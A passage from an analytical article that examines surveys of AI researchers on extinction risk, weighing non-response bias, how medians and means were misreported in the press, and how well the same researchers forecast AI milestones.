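| Equally likely | 58% | 51% | 38% |
| 1.2 times | 53% | 47% | 34% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 41% | 29% |
| 2 times | 41% | 35% | 23% |
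| 3 times | 31% | 26% | 17% |

The medians fall quickly if worried researchers were more likely to reply, but the share who see a substantial risk falls more slowly. Even if worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as others, almost a quarter of the field would still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. They would have to be about 5.5 times as likely to reply for that share to drop to one in ten.

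A true median just under 5% would hardly change the overall picture, so it matters more whether uneven response rates could have hidden a median of 1% or less. For that, researchers who put the risk above 1% must have been at least s/(1 − s) times as likely to respond as the rest, where s is their share of respondents. The published summaries don't give s, but anyone could count it in the anonymized answers online. The minimum ratio is 1.9 if s is 65% and 2.3 if s is 70%. On the general extinction question, the lowest quarter of answers probably ended at about 1%, in which case s is at most 75% and the minimum ratio is at most 3.

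In 2023, at least 64% of respondents gave some probability to the worst outcome, since 64% gave some to both the best and the worst. The median among all researchers, including those who didn't reply, could be 0% only if researchers who see any risk were at least 1.8 times as likely to reply as those who see none.

### Is a ratio of 1.37 realistic?

It is plausible that researchers interested in the topic were more likely to respond. In 2004 Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko invited people such as teachers and new parents to take telephone surveys on various subjects. The odds of cooperating were about 40% higher when the subject was likely to interest them. At a response rate near 15%, that means people likely to be interested would respond at about 1.3 times the rate of others.

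For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers outside industry were therefore at least one and a half times as likely to reply as those in it, and men were about one and a half times as likely to reply as women. If researchers' opinions of AI risk made as much difference to whether they replied as their employer did, that would be enough to push the true median below 5%.

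There is no direct evidence that researchers' opinions strongly affected who took part. People in industry may have less time for surveys, or employers who discourage them from answering. AI Impacts thinks opinion had little effect, and Grace gives several reasons in its FAQ, some much stronger than others.

### The invitation and the payment

The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people couldn't decide whether to reply based on what they thought of extinction questions. Interest in the topic could still have affected who replied, because some researchers care about the future of AI and others find it silly. Someone who thinks human-level machines are science fiction could delete the email without learning that the survey asks about extinction.

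The invitation also named some of the organizers and linked to earlier rounds of the survey, which had received a lot of press. AI Impacts replies that the linked pages don't give extinction much prominence and that few people seem to recognize the team. In 2024, four respondents mentioned Grace in their written comments, and two of them said they knew her.

Grace also varied the logos on the 2022 invitations. Some had the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI, and some had none. Before any reminders, between 8% and 9% of people replied with each combination of logos. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other things at the same time. Even a careful experiment comparing response rates would miss a change in who replied. If a logo attracted 50 worried researchers and put off 50 skeptical ones, the response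 rate would stay the same. Comparing the extinction answers under each logo would be a better test.

People could also open the survey, look at the questions and leave. In 2023, 492 people, 15% of those who opened it, left without answering anything. AI Impacts considers the possible bias small, partly because only the third page mentions extinction and many of these people had probably left by then. In the worst case, where all 492 would have answered below 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to 48.9%, and the median would drop below 5%. But the median would drop that far only if at least 93% of them would have answered below 5%, compared with 42% of the people who stayed. So AI Impacts is probably right, though it would help to know which page they left on.

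The $50 payment should help, because it gives people a reason to reply that is unrelated to their opinions. Before the main survey, Grace and colleagues offered the money to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

However, a higher response rate doesn't guarantee less bias. The $50 payment for about 16 minutes' work comes to nearly $190 an hour, which is a lot for a doctoral student but much less tempting for a senior researcher at an AI company. The pilot could also help show whether payment attracts people who are less worried. If the early volunteers who expected nothing gave higher extinction estimates than the people who expected $50, that would suggest bias among the volunteers. Grace and colleagues don't seem to have published this comparison, and with about a hundred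 replies in each group, it would detect only a large difference.

### Few people quit, but most never started

In 2023, 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end of the survey. AI Impacts calculates a pessimistic case in which the least concerned people in the sample were the 5% who left early and another 5% who skipped their direct extinction question. The median across the three direct questions would still be 5%. The calculation is sound, but it combines the three wordings. On the loss-of-control question alone, the absence of the least concerned 5% would be enough to explain the 10% median.

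But this evidence covers only people who started the survey, and the bigger question is about the 85% who never did. AI Impacts argues that if many researchers had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, many others should have quit on reaching those questions, and hardly anyone did.

That inference is fairly weak. People who reach the direct extinction questions have nearly finished the survey, and most will get $50 for completing it, so they have good reason to put up with a question they dislike. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, may be one such person. He told Scientific American that he later regretted taking part because he considered the questions about extinction baseless speculation.

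Some researchers decline to take part at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who already believe AI is an existential threat.

Nobody knows how common such refusals are. In 2024 AI Impacts included a link that people could use to explain why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them said they partly wanted to avoid consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as calls to slow AI down or less attention for other problems. Grace thinks at most around 10% of non-respondents could have such motives, and that even this would have a small effect on the results.

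A boycott would only slightly lower the share of researchers who answer 5% or more, but that could be enough to move the median below 5%. Suppose that 10% of the non-respondents are boycotting the survey, that all of them would answer below 5%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The true share would then be 53%, and the median would still be at least 5%. If one in six non-respondents is boycotting, as two of the 12 replies would suggest, the share is 49.6% and the median drops below 5%. Twelve self-selected replies aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

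### Margaret Mitchell's objection

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, got a survey invitation in 2023 and ignored it, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She told Scientific American that the people who reply are more likely to be junior people with less email to deal with, or those "who are keen to have their voices heard".

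Junior researchers seem to have been overrepresented among respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher. But this probably didn't affect the extinction figures much, because Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes.

The other differences in participation also look harmless:

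- **Industry.** People in industry replied much less often, but the median on the extinction questions was 5% both for them and for academics.
- **Gender.** Women replied less often and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They are only about a tenth of the people invited. If half as many women as men gave at least 5%, correcting their numbers would lower the overall share by about one point.
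- **Region.** People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average. Respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. Correcting for this would therefore raise the estimates a little.

This list is weak evidence that the sample was representative. Employer, gender and region are only weakly related to views on extinction, so a sample that matched the field perfectly on all three could still contain far too many worried people. Political polls have the same problem when they include the right number of women and pensioners but too many people who are very interested in politics.

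Mitchell's second group, people who are keen to be heard, is therefore the one that matters, but public profiles don't show who is keen. These people could be worried about extinction risk or dismissive of it, since researchers who are tired of hearing about it also have a reason to reply.

### People who had hardly thought about it

The best evidence against a large bias is that only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines. This was the top answer, and the survey illustrated it with "This has been a particular interest of mine". Nearly everyone who works on AI safety would presumably choose it, so they probably make up no more than a tenth of the sample.

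This group is too small to have produced the 5% median on the broad outcome question. Even if everyone in it gave at least 5%, removing them all would still leave 53% of the remaining respondents at 5% or more. The group could be large enough to account for the 10% median on the loss-of-control question, where the same calculation lowers the share at 10% or more to about 46%.

AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". The survey's example was that it had come up in a few conversations. Their median on the direct extinction questions was also 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey in order to warn the world about AI.

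This is a good argument against the explanation that committed activists produced the result, but a weaker one against selection in general. Some non-respondents have also thought little about the subject, and they may have ignored the email because they find the idea foolish. If so, the respondents who had thought little are more open to the idea than the non-respondents who had thought little, and their median is biased too. AI Impacts hasn't said what share of these respondents answered at least 5%. It could also be barely over half, in which case a few more low answers would lower their median.

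One figure in the preprint is almost certainly a mistake. It lists 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject as giving more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. If that were correct, interest in the subject would be a powerful source of bias. But the preprint also gives the first group's median as 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. And since only 38% of the whole sample answered 10% or more, the 71% would leave almost nobody in the middle group who did. The gap on the direct extinction questions, with medians of 9% and 5%, is a better guide to the size of the bias.

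These checks make it unlikely that non-response alone produced the concern. A modest difference in willingness to reply could still mean that the true median is 2% or 3% rather than 5%, and none of the checks can detect a difference of that size. AI Impacts accepts that it could do more and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the extra respondents answer differently.

### Asking a different group

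Non-response is about which members of a group reply. The choice of group can matter far more.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the source of the experiment with odds, had 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100. They published the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to publication.

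| Group | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biorisk experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| Machine learning researchers (ESPAI) | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

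The highest median is about 66 times the lowest. Among the four ESPAI wordings, the highest median was only twice the lowest.

Part of that 66-fold difference comes from differences between the questions. The tournament asked only about extinction, while the summit's question also covered disempowerment, which several attendees said need not be a disaster. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. AI also advanced a great deal between 2022 and 2026. But the medians of the four tournament groups differ by a factor of more than 12, even though all four answered the same question in the same year.

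The tournament groups were small, so their medians are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts is 0.49% to 10%, which includes the ESPAI's 5%. For the superforecasters it is 0.10% to 0.75%. The difference between AI experts and machine learning researchers could therefore be due to chance or to the narrower outcome. The superforecasters' median is much harder to reconcile with the ESPAI's.

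The safety leaders' answers were even further from the typical researcher's. Their mean was 34%, the middle half of their answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine of the 59 said 70% or more. The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, the same as the ESPAI median.

This is unsurprising for such a group, since people who think the danger is tiny rarely build a career on preventing it. It would be wrong to quote their 25% as the view of AI researchers, or even of AI safety researchers in general. But superforecasters are a selected group too. Most are not AI specialists, and their track records are for events that resolve within months or a few years.

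The summit figures also give a sense of how much a few very worried people can distort the ESPAI's mean. If the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the subject gave the same mean as the safety leaders, 34%, removing them would lower the general extinction question's mean from 16.2% to about 14.2%. That is a noticeable change, but respondents without a particular interest would still account for most of the mean.

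AI Impacts also chose which venues to draw the ESPAI's population from. Mitchell complains that it leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES, whose authors have thought more than most about the harm AI can do. They might well give lower probabilities of extinction, because many consider extinction risk a distraction from existing problems, but nobody has asked them the ESPAI's questions. The survey also misses people at AI companies who don't publish at the six venues, including some who build the most advanced systems.

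## Which figure should be reported, and what goes wrong when it is quoted?

The 2023 ESPAI received 1,321 answers to its general extinction question. The median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or something like it, the mean was 16%, and nearly half of the respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. A journalist could report any of these three figures as the view of AI researchers.

In the abstract of their preprint, Grace and colleagues chose to report the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or higher, which was 37.8% to 51.4%. This range is the spread across the four questions, but it is easy to mistake for a margin of error.

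### Twenty invented answers

A small example shows how the figures come apart. Suppose that 20 researchers give these percentages:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 50, 60, 80

The numbers are made up, but they are distributed roughly like the real ones. The middle half runs from 2% to 20%, and the standard deviation is about 22 points.

The tenth and eleventh answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 320, so the arithmetic mean is 320/20, or 16%. Nine of the 20 people answered at least 10%, a share of 45%. The geometric mean multiplies the answers together and takes the twentieth root:

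(x₁ × x₂ × … × x₂₀)^(1/20).

Two of the answers are 0, so the product is 0 and so is the geometric mean. The table shows how a few small changes to the answers affect each figure.

| | As given | Both 0s become 0.1 | Two 5s become 10s | The 80 becomes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 16% | 16% | 16.5% | 13% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Share answering at least 10% | 45% | 45% | 55% | 45% |

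The median is the best single description of a typical respondent. One extremely high estimate can't move it, but it can double if two people change their answers from one round number to the next, such as from 5% to 10%.

The arithmetic mean suits cost-benefit calculations if every respondent is equally likely to be right. Picking one of the 20 respondents at random and adopting that person's estimate would give 16% on average. However, the three respondents who answered 50%, 60% and 80% account for 190 of the 320 percentage points in the total, so whether the mean is believable depends mostly on whether their estimates are.

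The geometric mean treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as equal to the step from 1% to 10%, which makes sense when people disagree by factors of ten or more. But the result depends largely on how the analyst handles answers of zero. Leaving them out gives 8%, replacing them with 0.1% gives 5.2%, and replacing them with one in a million gives 2.6%.

The real survey has the same problem on a larger scale. In 2022 a quarter of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome exactly 0%, so making the number that replaces those zeros ten times smaller divides the geometric mean by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. Grace replied that it hardly matters whether a 0% really stands for some tiny fraction. That is correct for the median and the arithmetic mean, but it would be badly wrong for the geometric mean.

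Some forecasters take the geometric mean of the odds instead, because the combined chances of catastrophe and of no catastrophe then add up to 100%. This gives 9.4% for the invented answers when the zeros are left out. Zeros are still a problem with this method, and an answer of 100% would be one too.

The share above a threshold is the easiest figure to understand, since it counts people, but a small change in wording can alter it. In the example, 45% answered *at least* 10%, but only 30% answered *more than* 10%, because three people chose exactly 10%. AI Impacts itself got this wrong in a post of 4 January 2024, which DailyAI reproduced, when it wrote that about a third to a half of respondents "give over 10%". IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* copied the same mistake from the preprint, and also called the 5% median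 a "mean prediction".

For a single sentence in a newspaper, the best choice is probably the median and the share of researchers who answered 10% or above. Quoting the median or the mean alone makes researchers seem to agree on the size of the risk, which looks small with the median and large with the mean.

### How "half of AI researchers" spread

The best-known survey result comes from the 2022 question about loss of control, which 162 people answered with a median of 10%. In March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, released a recording of a talk about the dangers of a race to deploy AI. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, they tell the audience that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction "from our inability to control AI" at 10% or more, and compare this to boarding a plane when half of its engineers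 think there is a 10% chance it will crash. The same statistic is the first takeaway listed on the podcast page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023).

On the day the podcast came out, Harris and Raskin also published a *New York Times* essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) opened with the airplane and gave the number of people in the survey as "over 700". A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark replaced the airplane with an asteroid in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), and wrote twice that half of the field's researchers put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or higher. BroBible's headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, left out the 10%.

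Each version lost something different:

| Version | At least 10% | "Or similar" disempowerment | Loss of control | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Humane Technology | kept | dropped | kept | dropped |
| Harari and colleagues | kept | kept | dropped | wrong |
| Tegmark | kept | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| BroBible's headline | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |

The "over 700" is wrong because only 162 of the 738 people who took the survey answered the question with the 10% median. Harari and colleagues also describe the risk as coming from "future A.I. systems", without mentioning control. That is close to the wording of the general extinction question, which had a median of 5%. They call the respondents researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but AI Impacts chose them for having published at one of two conferences, regardless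 of their employer.

BroBible's headline leaves out the 10%, so it probably understates the result. Three quarters of the 2022 respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome a chance above zero, so considerably more than half thought something of the kind *could* happen.

Leaving out the loss-of-control condition distorted the result less than the medians suggest. The median for the general question is half that for the loss-of-control question, but in 2023 the share answering at least 10% was only slightly lower, at 47% compared with 51%. In 2022, 48% of the 559 people who answered the broad outcome question gave the worst outcome at least 10%. "About half gave at least 10%" was therefore a fair summary of the 2022 survey, and those 559 answers supported it better than the 162 people were using.

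The NBC presenter Lester Holt came close to putting it that way in an interview with Harris and Raskin, transcribed in the forum post *Video Link*. He reported that nearly half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". Both the share and the wording match those of the broad outcome question.

Leaving out disempowerment is harder to excuse, because respondents may have been thinking mostly of futures in which people survive. AI Impacts warns that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead for this reason. The airplane and asteroid comparisons are even more misleading, because everybody dies in both.

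### A fact-check with its own mistake

In May 2023 the Swedish writer Mathias Sundin traced the claim from Harris to Tegmark and Harari. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), he correctly points out that only 162 people answered the question, and that a very similar question had a median answer half as high.

Sundin's main objection is that the question had a response rate of 4%. He divides the 162 people who answered it by the 4,271 whom AI Impacts contacted, which treats everyone who never saw the question as having refused to answer it. AI Impacts had put it to only a random part of the sample. The relevant figure for non-response bias is the 17% of invited researchers who took the survey. By Sundin's method, the hundred-year question of 2023 would have a response rate of 3.5%, and the rate would fall every time a survey team added another version of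 a question.

With only 162 answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 58%, but quoting it as "half" would be roughly right at either end.

Sundin has a stronger case when he complains that the quoted figures covered only the danger. On the broad question, the 2022 respondents gave the two good outcomes means of 24% and 26%, and the two bad ones 17% and 14%. He jokes that "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise" would be as good a headline. In March 2023, AI Impacts had added up the two bad outcomes instead, reporting that researchers gave, on average, a 31% chance of AI making the world markedly worse. Both sums are correct, but either one alone would give readers a very different impression from the other.

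AI Impacts published the 31% alongside a chart of every person's answer. That is about as complete as reporting can get, but some readers still misread the result. One commenter wrote of an industry whose "consensual prediction" is that its work is "fairly likely" to end in an extinction-level catastrophe. The median answer on the chart was 5%, and another commenter objected that the chart showed no consensus.

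### The average researcher and the revolver

When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, a social media post reproduced in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief (2024) said that the "average AI researcher" sees a 16% chance that AI causes extinction, or "literal Russian Roulette odds". The arithmetic is roughly right, since one bullet in six chambers gives a 16.7% chance of death and the mean answer to the general extinction question was 16.2%.

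The post mistakenly treated the mean of many answers as one person's view. David Krueger teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal and founded a nonprofit that warns about AI. In a 2026 opinion piece for Common Dreams, he asked how AI's benefits could be worth "the one-in-six chance of doom the average researcher assigns". He doesn't name a survey, but the number fits the 2023 mean.

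In everyday English, "the average researcher" means a typical researcher, and a typical researcher did not put the risk at one in six. More than half of the people who answered the general question put it below 10%. Most of the mean comes from the upper half of the answers, so it reflects how high the worried researchers' estimates are as much as how many worried researchers there are.

Krueger is weighing costs against benefits, so the mean is a defensible choice. But he leaves out the spread, the date of the survey (almost three years old by then), any definition of "doom", and the mean of 9% from another question in the same survey. He could have written "the mean estimate was 16%, though most researchers gave less than 10%" and kept his argument, with only some loss of force.

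### 5%, or at least 5%?

Most news coverage in January 2024 used the median. Scientific American described the headlines as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Several outlets misstated who held this view.

Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority of researchers "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat. The AI Daily Brief wrote that 58% of them gave "approximately" 5%. Both drop the words "at least". On the broad outcome question, 58% gave 5% or more and 38% gave 10% or more, so only about 20% gave an answer from 5% to just under 10%. Most of that majority therefore gave at least 10%, and omitting "at least" makes them sound much less worried than they were. Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers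 claim* (2024) shows that a headline can include the qualifier.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* mixed up two questions. It described a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the question about loss of control had a median answer of 10%.

Slips like these are easy to make because the survey produces both percentages of people and percentages of probability, and a sentence containing both is clumsy. An accurate summary is longer than a headline but fits in one sentence: in October 2023, 1,321 AI researchers in a survey with a 15% response rate estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%, their mean was 16%, and 47% gave a chance of at least 10%.

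## How accurate have these researchers' other predictions been?

Forecasts of human extinction are hard to score because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one, and one that hasn't come true yet still could. But the people who gave extinction estimates in the 2023 ESPAI also forecast, between them, when AI would reach 39 narrower milestones, and it has now reached some of these. Each respondent was asked about four milestones, so Grace and colleagues collected around 250 forecasts for each one. They combined these the same way as the HLMI forecasts and published the year when the average probability curve reaches 50%.

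The survey counted a task as feasible once "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", even if no lab wanted to. A task that a lab first completed in September 2026 may therefore have been feasible in late 2025, so tasks completed earlier than predicted may have become feasible slightly earlier still.

### How to score a 50% date

Someone who gives a 50% date thinks the milestone is as likely to come before it as after it. One early arrival doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see half of milestones come early. A long run of errors in the same direction would suggest bias, just as ten heads in a row would suggest an unfair coin.

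Counting early and late arrivals doesn't work yet, though. A milestone with a 50% date of 2050 can't be late until 2050, so in 2026 it has either come early or not come yet. It is fairer to add up the forecast probabilities of each milestone arriving by now and compare the total with the number that have arrived.

This takes a shortcut, because the survey reports mostly give only the 50% dates. If a milestone has the same chance of arriving every year and its 50% date is T years away, the probability that it arrives within t years is

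1 − 0.5^(t/T).

The shortcut can be checked against two forecasts for which Grace and colleagues also published a 10% date. The 50% date for HLMI was 24 years away, so the formula gives an 11% chance within four years, by 2027, and the researchers' forecast for that year was 10%. The 50% date for the automation of all occupations was 93 years away, so the formula gives a 10% chance within 14 years, by 2037, which matches the researchers' forecast.

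### Nine milestones

The table covers nine tasks from the 2023 survey. The last column uses the formula, with three years between the survey and now. For four tasks, the text in the survey reports gives only a latest possible date, so the percentages for those tasks are minimums.

| Task | 50% date | Outcome by December 2026 | Forecast chance by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple, readable Python code | Earliest of the 39 | Possible before the survey | – |
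| Write a good high school history essay | Second earliest | Possible before the survey | – |
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | Done | 34% or more |
| Fine-tune an open language model | By 2028 | Done | 34% or more |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | By 2033 | Done | 19% or more |
| Find and patch a security flaw in popular software | By 2033 | Done | 19% or more |
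| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not done | 12% |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Arguable | 9% |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2050 | Done | 7% |

The first two rows shouldn't count as misses. AI Impacts kept old tasks on the list even if AI could already do them, and the curves it fits assign no probability to dates before the survey, so a task that AI had already mastered had to get a future date. The respondents' answers in the previous round do look poorly informed, however. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, they thought AI was still years away from writing history essays and answering easily Googleable questions.

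For the other seven tasks, the forecast probabilities add up to 1.3, and the true total is probably below two. If the forecasts were right, AI should have managed one or two of these tasks by now, but it has managed five, or six if you count the theorems.

The website and fine-tuning tasks are ordinary jobs for coding agents in 2026, so the forecast of "by 2028" was only slightly cautious. AI systems did the Putnam and security tasks several years earlier than forecast. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, automated systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and wrote patches for 11. That November, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best student scored 90.

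### Mathematics came decades early

The last row is the biggest miss. The task was to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% date 27 years away, the latest of all 39 tasks and three years later than the date for HLMI, when machines would do everything better than people.

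Less than three years later, in September 2026, an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they can, and the company published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account that it set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and got this solution after about 88 hours. This is very close to the task in the survey. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that the solution took about 10,000 AI agents, but the survey's definition of "feasible" allows for the resources of the richest labs.

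Credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the problem for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says OpenAI started only after hearing about their progress. Buckmaster also asked whether the model had been trained on their drafts, which they had written with OpenAI's tools, and says OpenAI didn't answer. If it had been, the phrase "without more input from humans" would overstate the model's independence.

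The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is more famous but fits the survey's wording less well than Navier–Stokes because it involved human input. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced the proof on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

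The theorem milestone is harder to judge. AI systems now regularly prove publishable results, but the full question also requires them to come up with the theorems themselves. Most of the best-known results answer questions people had already posed. Even if this milestone is still some way off, it would arrive later than predicted only if it took another 19 years.

### Is the sample fair?

One or two arrivals were expected and five occurred, which is only limited evidence of poor forecasting, for two reasons.

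One is that the arrivals are not independent. The same kind of general-purpose model writes code, finds security flaws and proves theorems, so respondents who underestimated these models would make the same mistake in forecasting all of those tasks. The five early arrivals may therefore be closer to one surprise than to five separate ones.

Successes are also easier to verify than failures. Labs announce when they solve a famous problem, but not when a robot still can't wire a house, so choosing tasks with clear outcomes favors tasks that were achieved early. The survey's other robot tasks, which include folding laundry, assembling LEGO sets and winning a 5-kilometer street race, all had 50% dates by 2033, so a robot that still can't do one of them wouldn't show that the forecast was too optimistic. Scoring all 39 tasks against the full published curves would be better than scoring nine with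 a shortcut.

Older forecasts include some clear errors in the other direction. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by early 2022, but it couldn't do so by then. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) compared the survey's milestones with what AI could do by February 2023 and judged that text generation and coding had advanced faster than predicted, but game playing and robotics more slowly. Levermore took the results as slight evidence that the experts were generally right about which areas would advance fastest.

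In 2023, respondents expected a robot to wire a house ten years before an AI system solved a long-standing mathematical problem, but AI solved such a problem first.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The forecasts have also changed a great deal between surveys. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Fourteen months later, in October 2023, it was 2047, which is 13 years earlier. Over the same period, the 50% date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116.

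The most likely cause of this change is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys. The new conferences in the 2023 sample don't explain it, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that differed by only about three months from the other respondents' dates.

A forecast that reflects everything the forecasters know should rarely move by 13 years, though a surprise can justify a change. This one moved that far as soon as researchers saw a much better chatbot. Either the earlier date was poorly thought out or the later one was an overreaction, and events since then make an overreaction look less likely.

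The shift was much smaller for individual tasks. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Compared with 2016, 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Part of that shift must come from the rule that dates can't lie in the past, rather than from greater pessimism about progress. If a task had a 50% date of 2020 in the 2016 survey, its date in the 2023 survey had to be later, even if AI had mastered it in 2019.

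Forecasts for some tasks moved much more than others. Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds among respondents who named a year for each probability, using averages that exclude the most extreme answers. The date for writing a bestselling novel or story came forward by about six years and the date for matching the best Putnam students by about three, while the date for publishable theorems moved by no more than a month or so. The margin of error for each of the two mathematics tasks was seven or eight years either way, so the real changes could have been quite different. Still, the forecasts that moved most were for writing bestselling fiction and answering questions that have no definite answer, so respondents seem to have updated most on what they had just seen a chatbot do. Early chatbots wrote fluent prose but often got sums wrong, which gave no obvious reason to expect a proof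 about fluid dynamics three years later.

### Did other forecasters do better?

Other forecasters, like the ESPAI respondents, have underestimated AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, organized a forecasting contest on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH by June 2022, but it scored 50%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the contest's second year, while superforecasters still expected too little progress.

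Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast both near-term events and extinction, which allows a direct comparison. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by then. Four were about AI performance, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
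|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The superforecasters also gave by far the lowest estimate of extinction from AI. Their larger errors may be a reason to doubt that estimate, but they do not show that it is wrong.

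The experts were more accurate on AI, but across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' lead on AI could therefore come partly from a tendency to expect fast change in one's own field, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

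Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Institute explains that these rules do well because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

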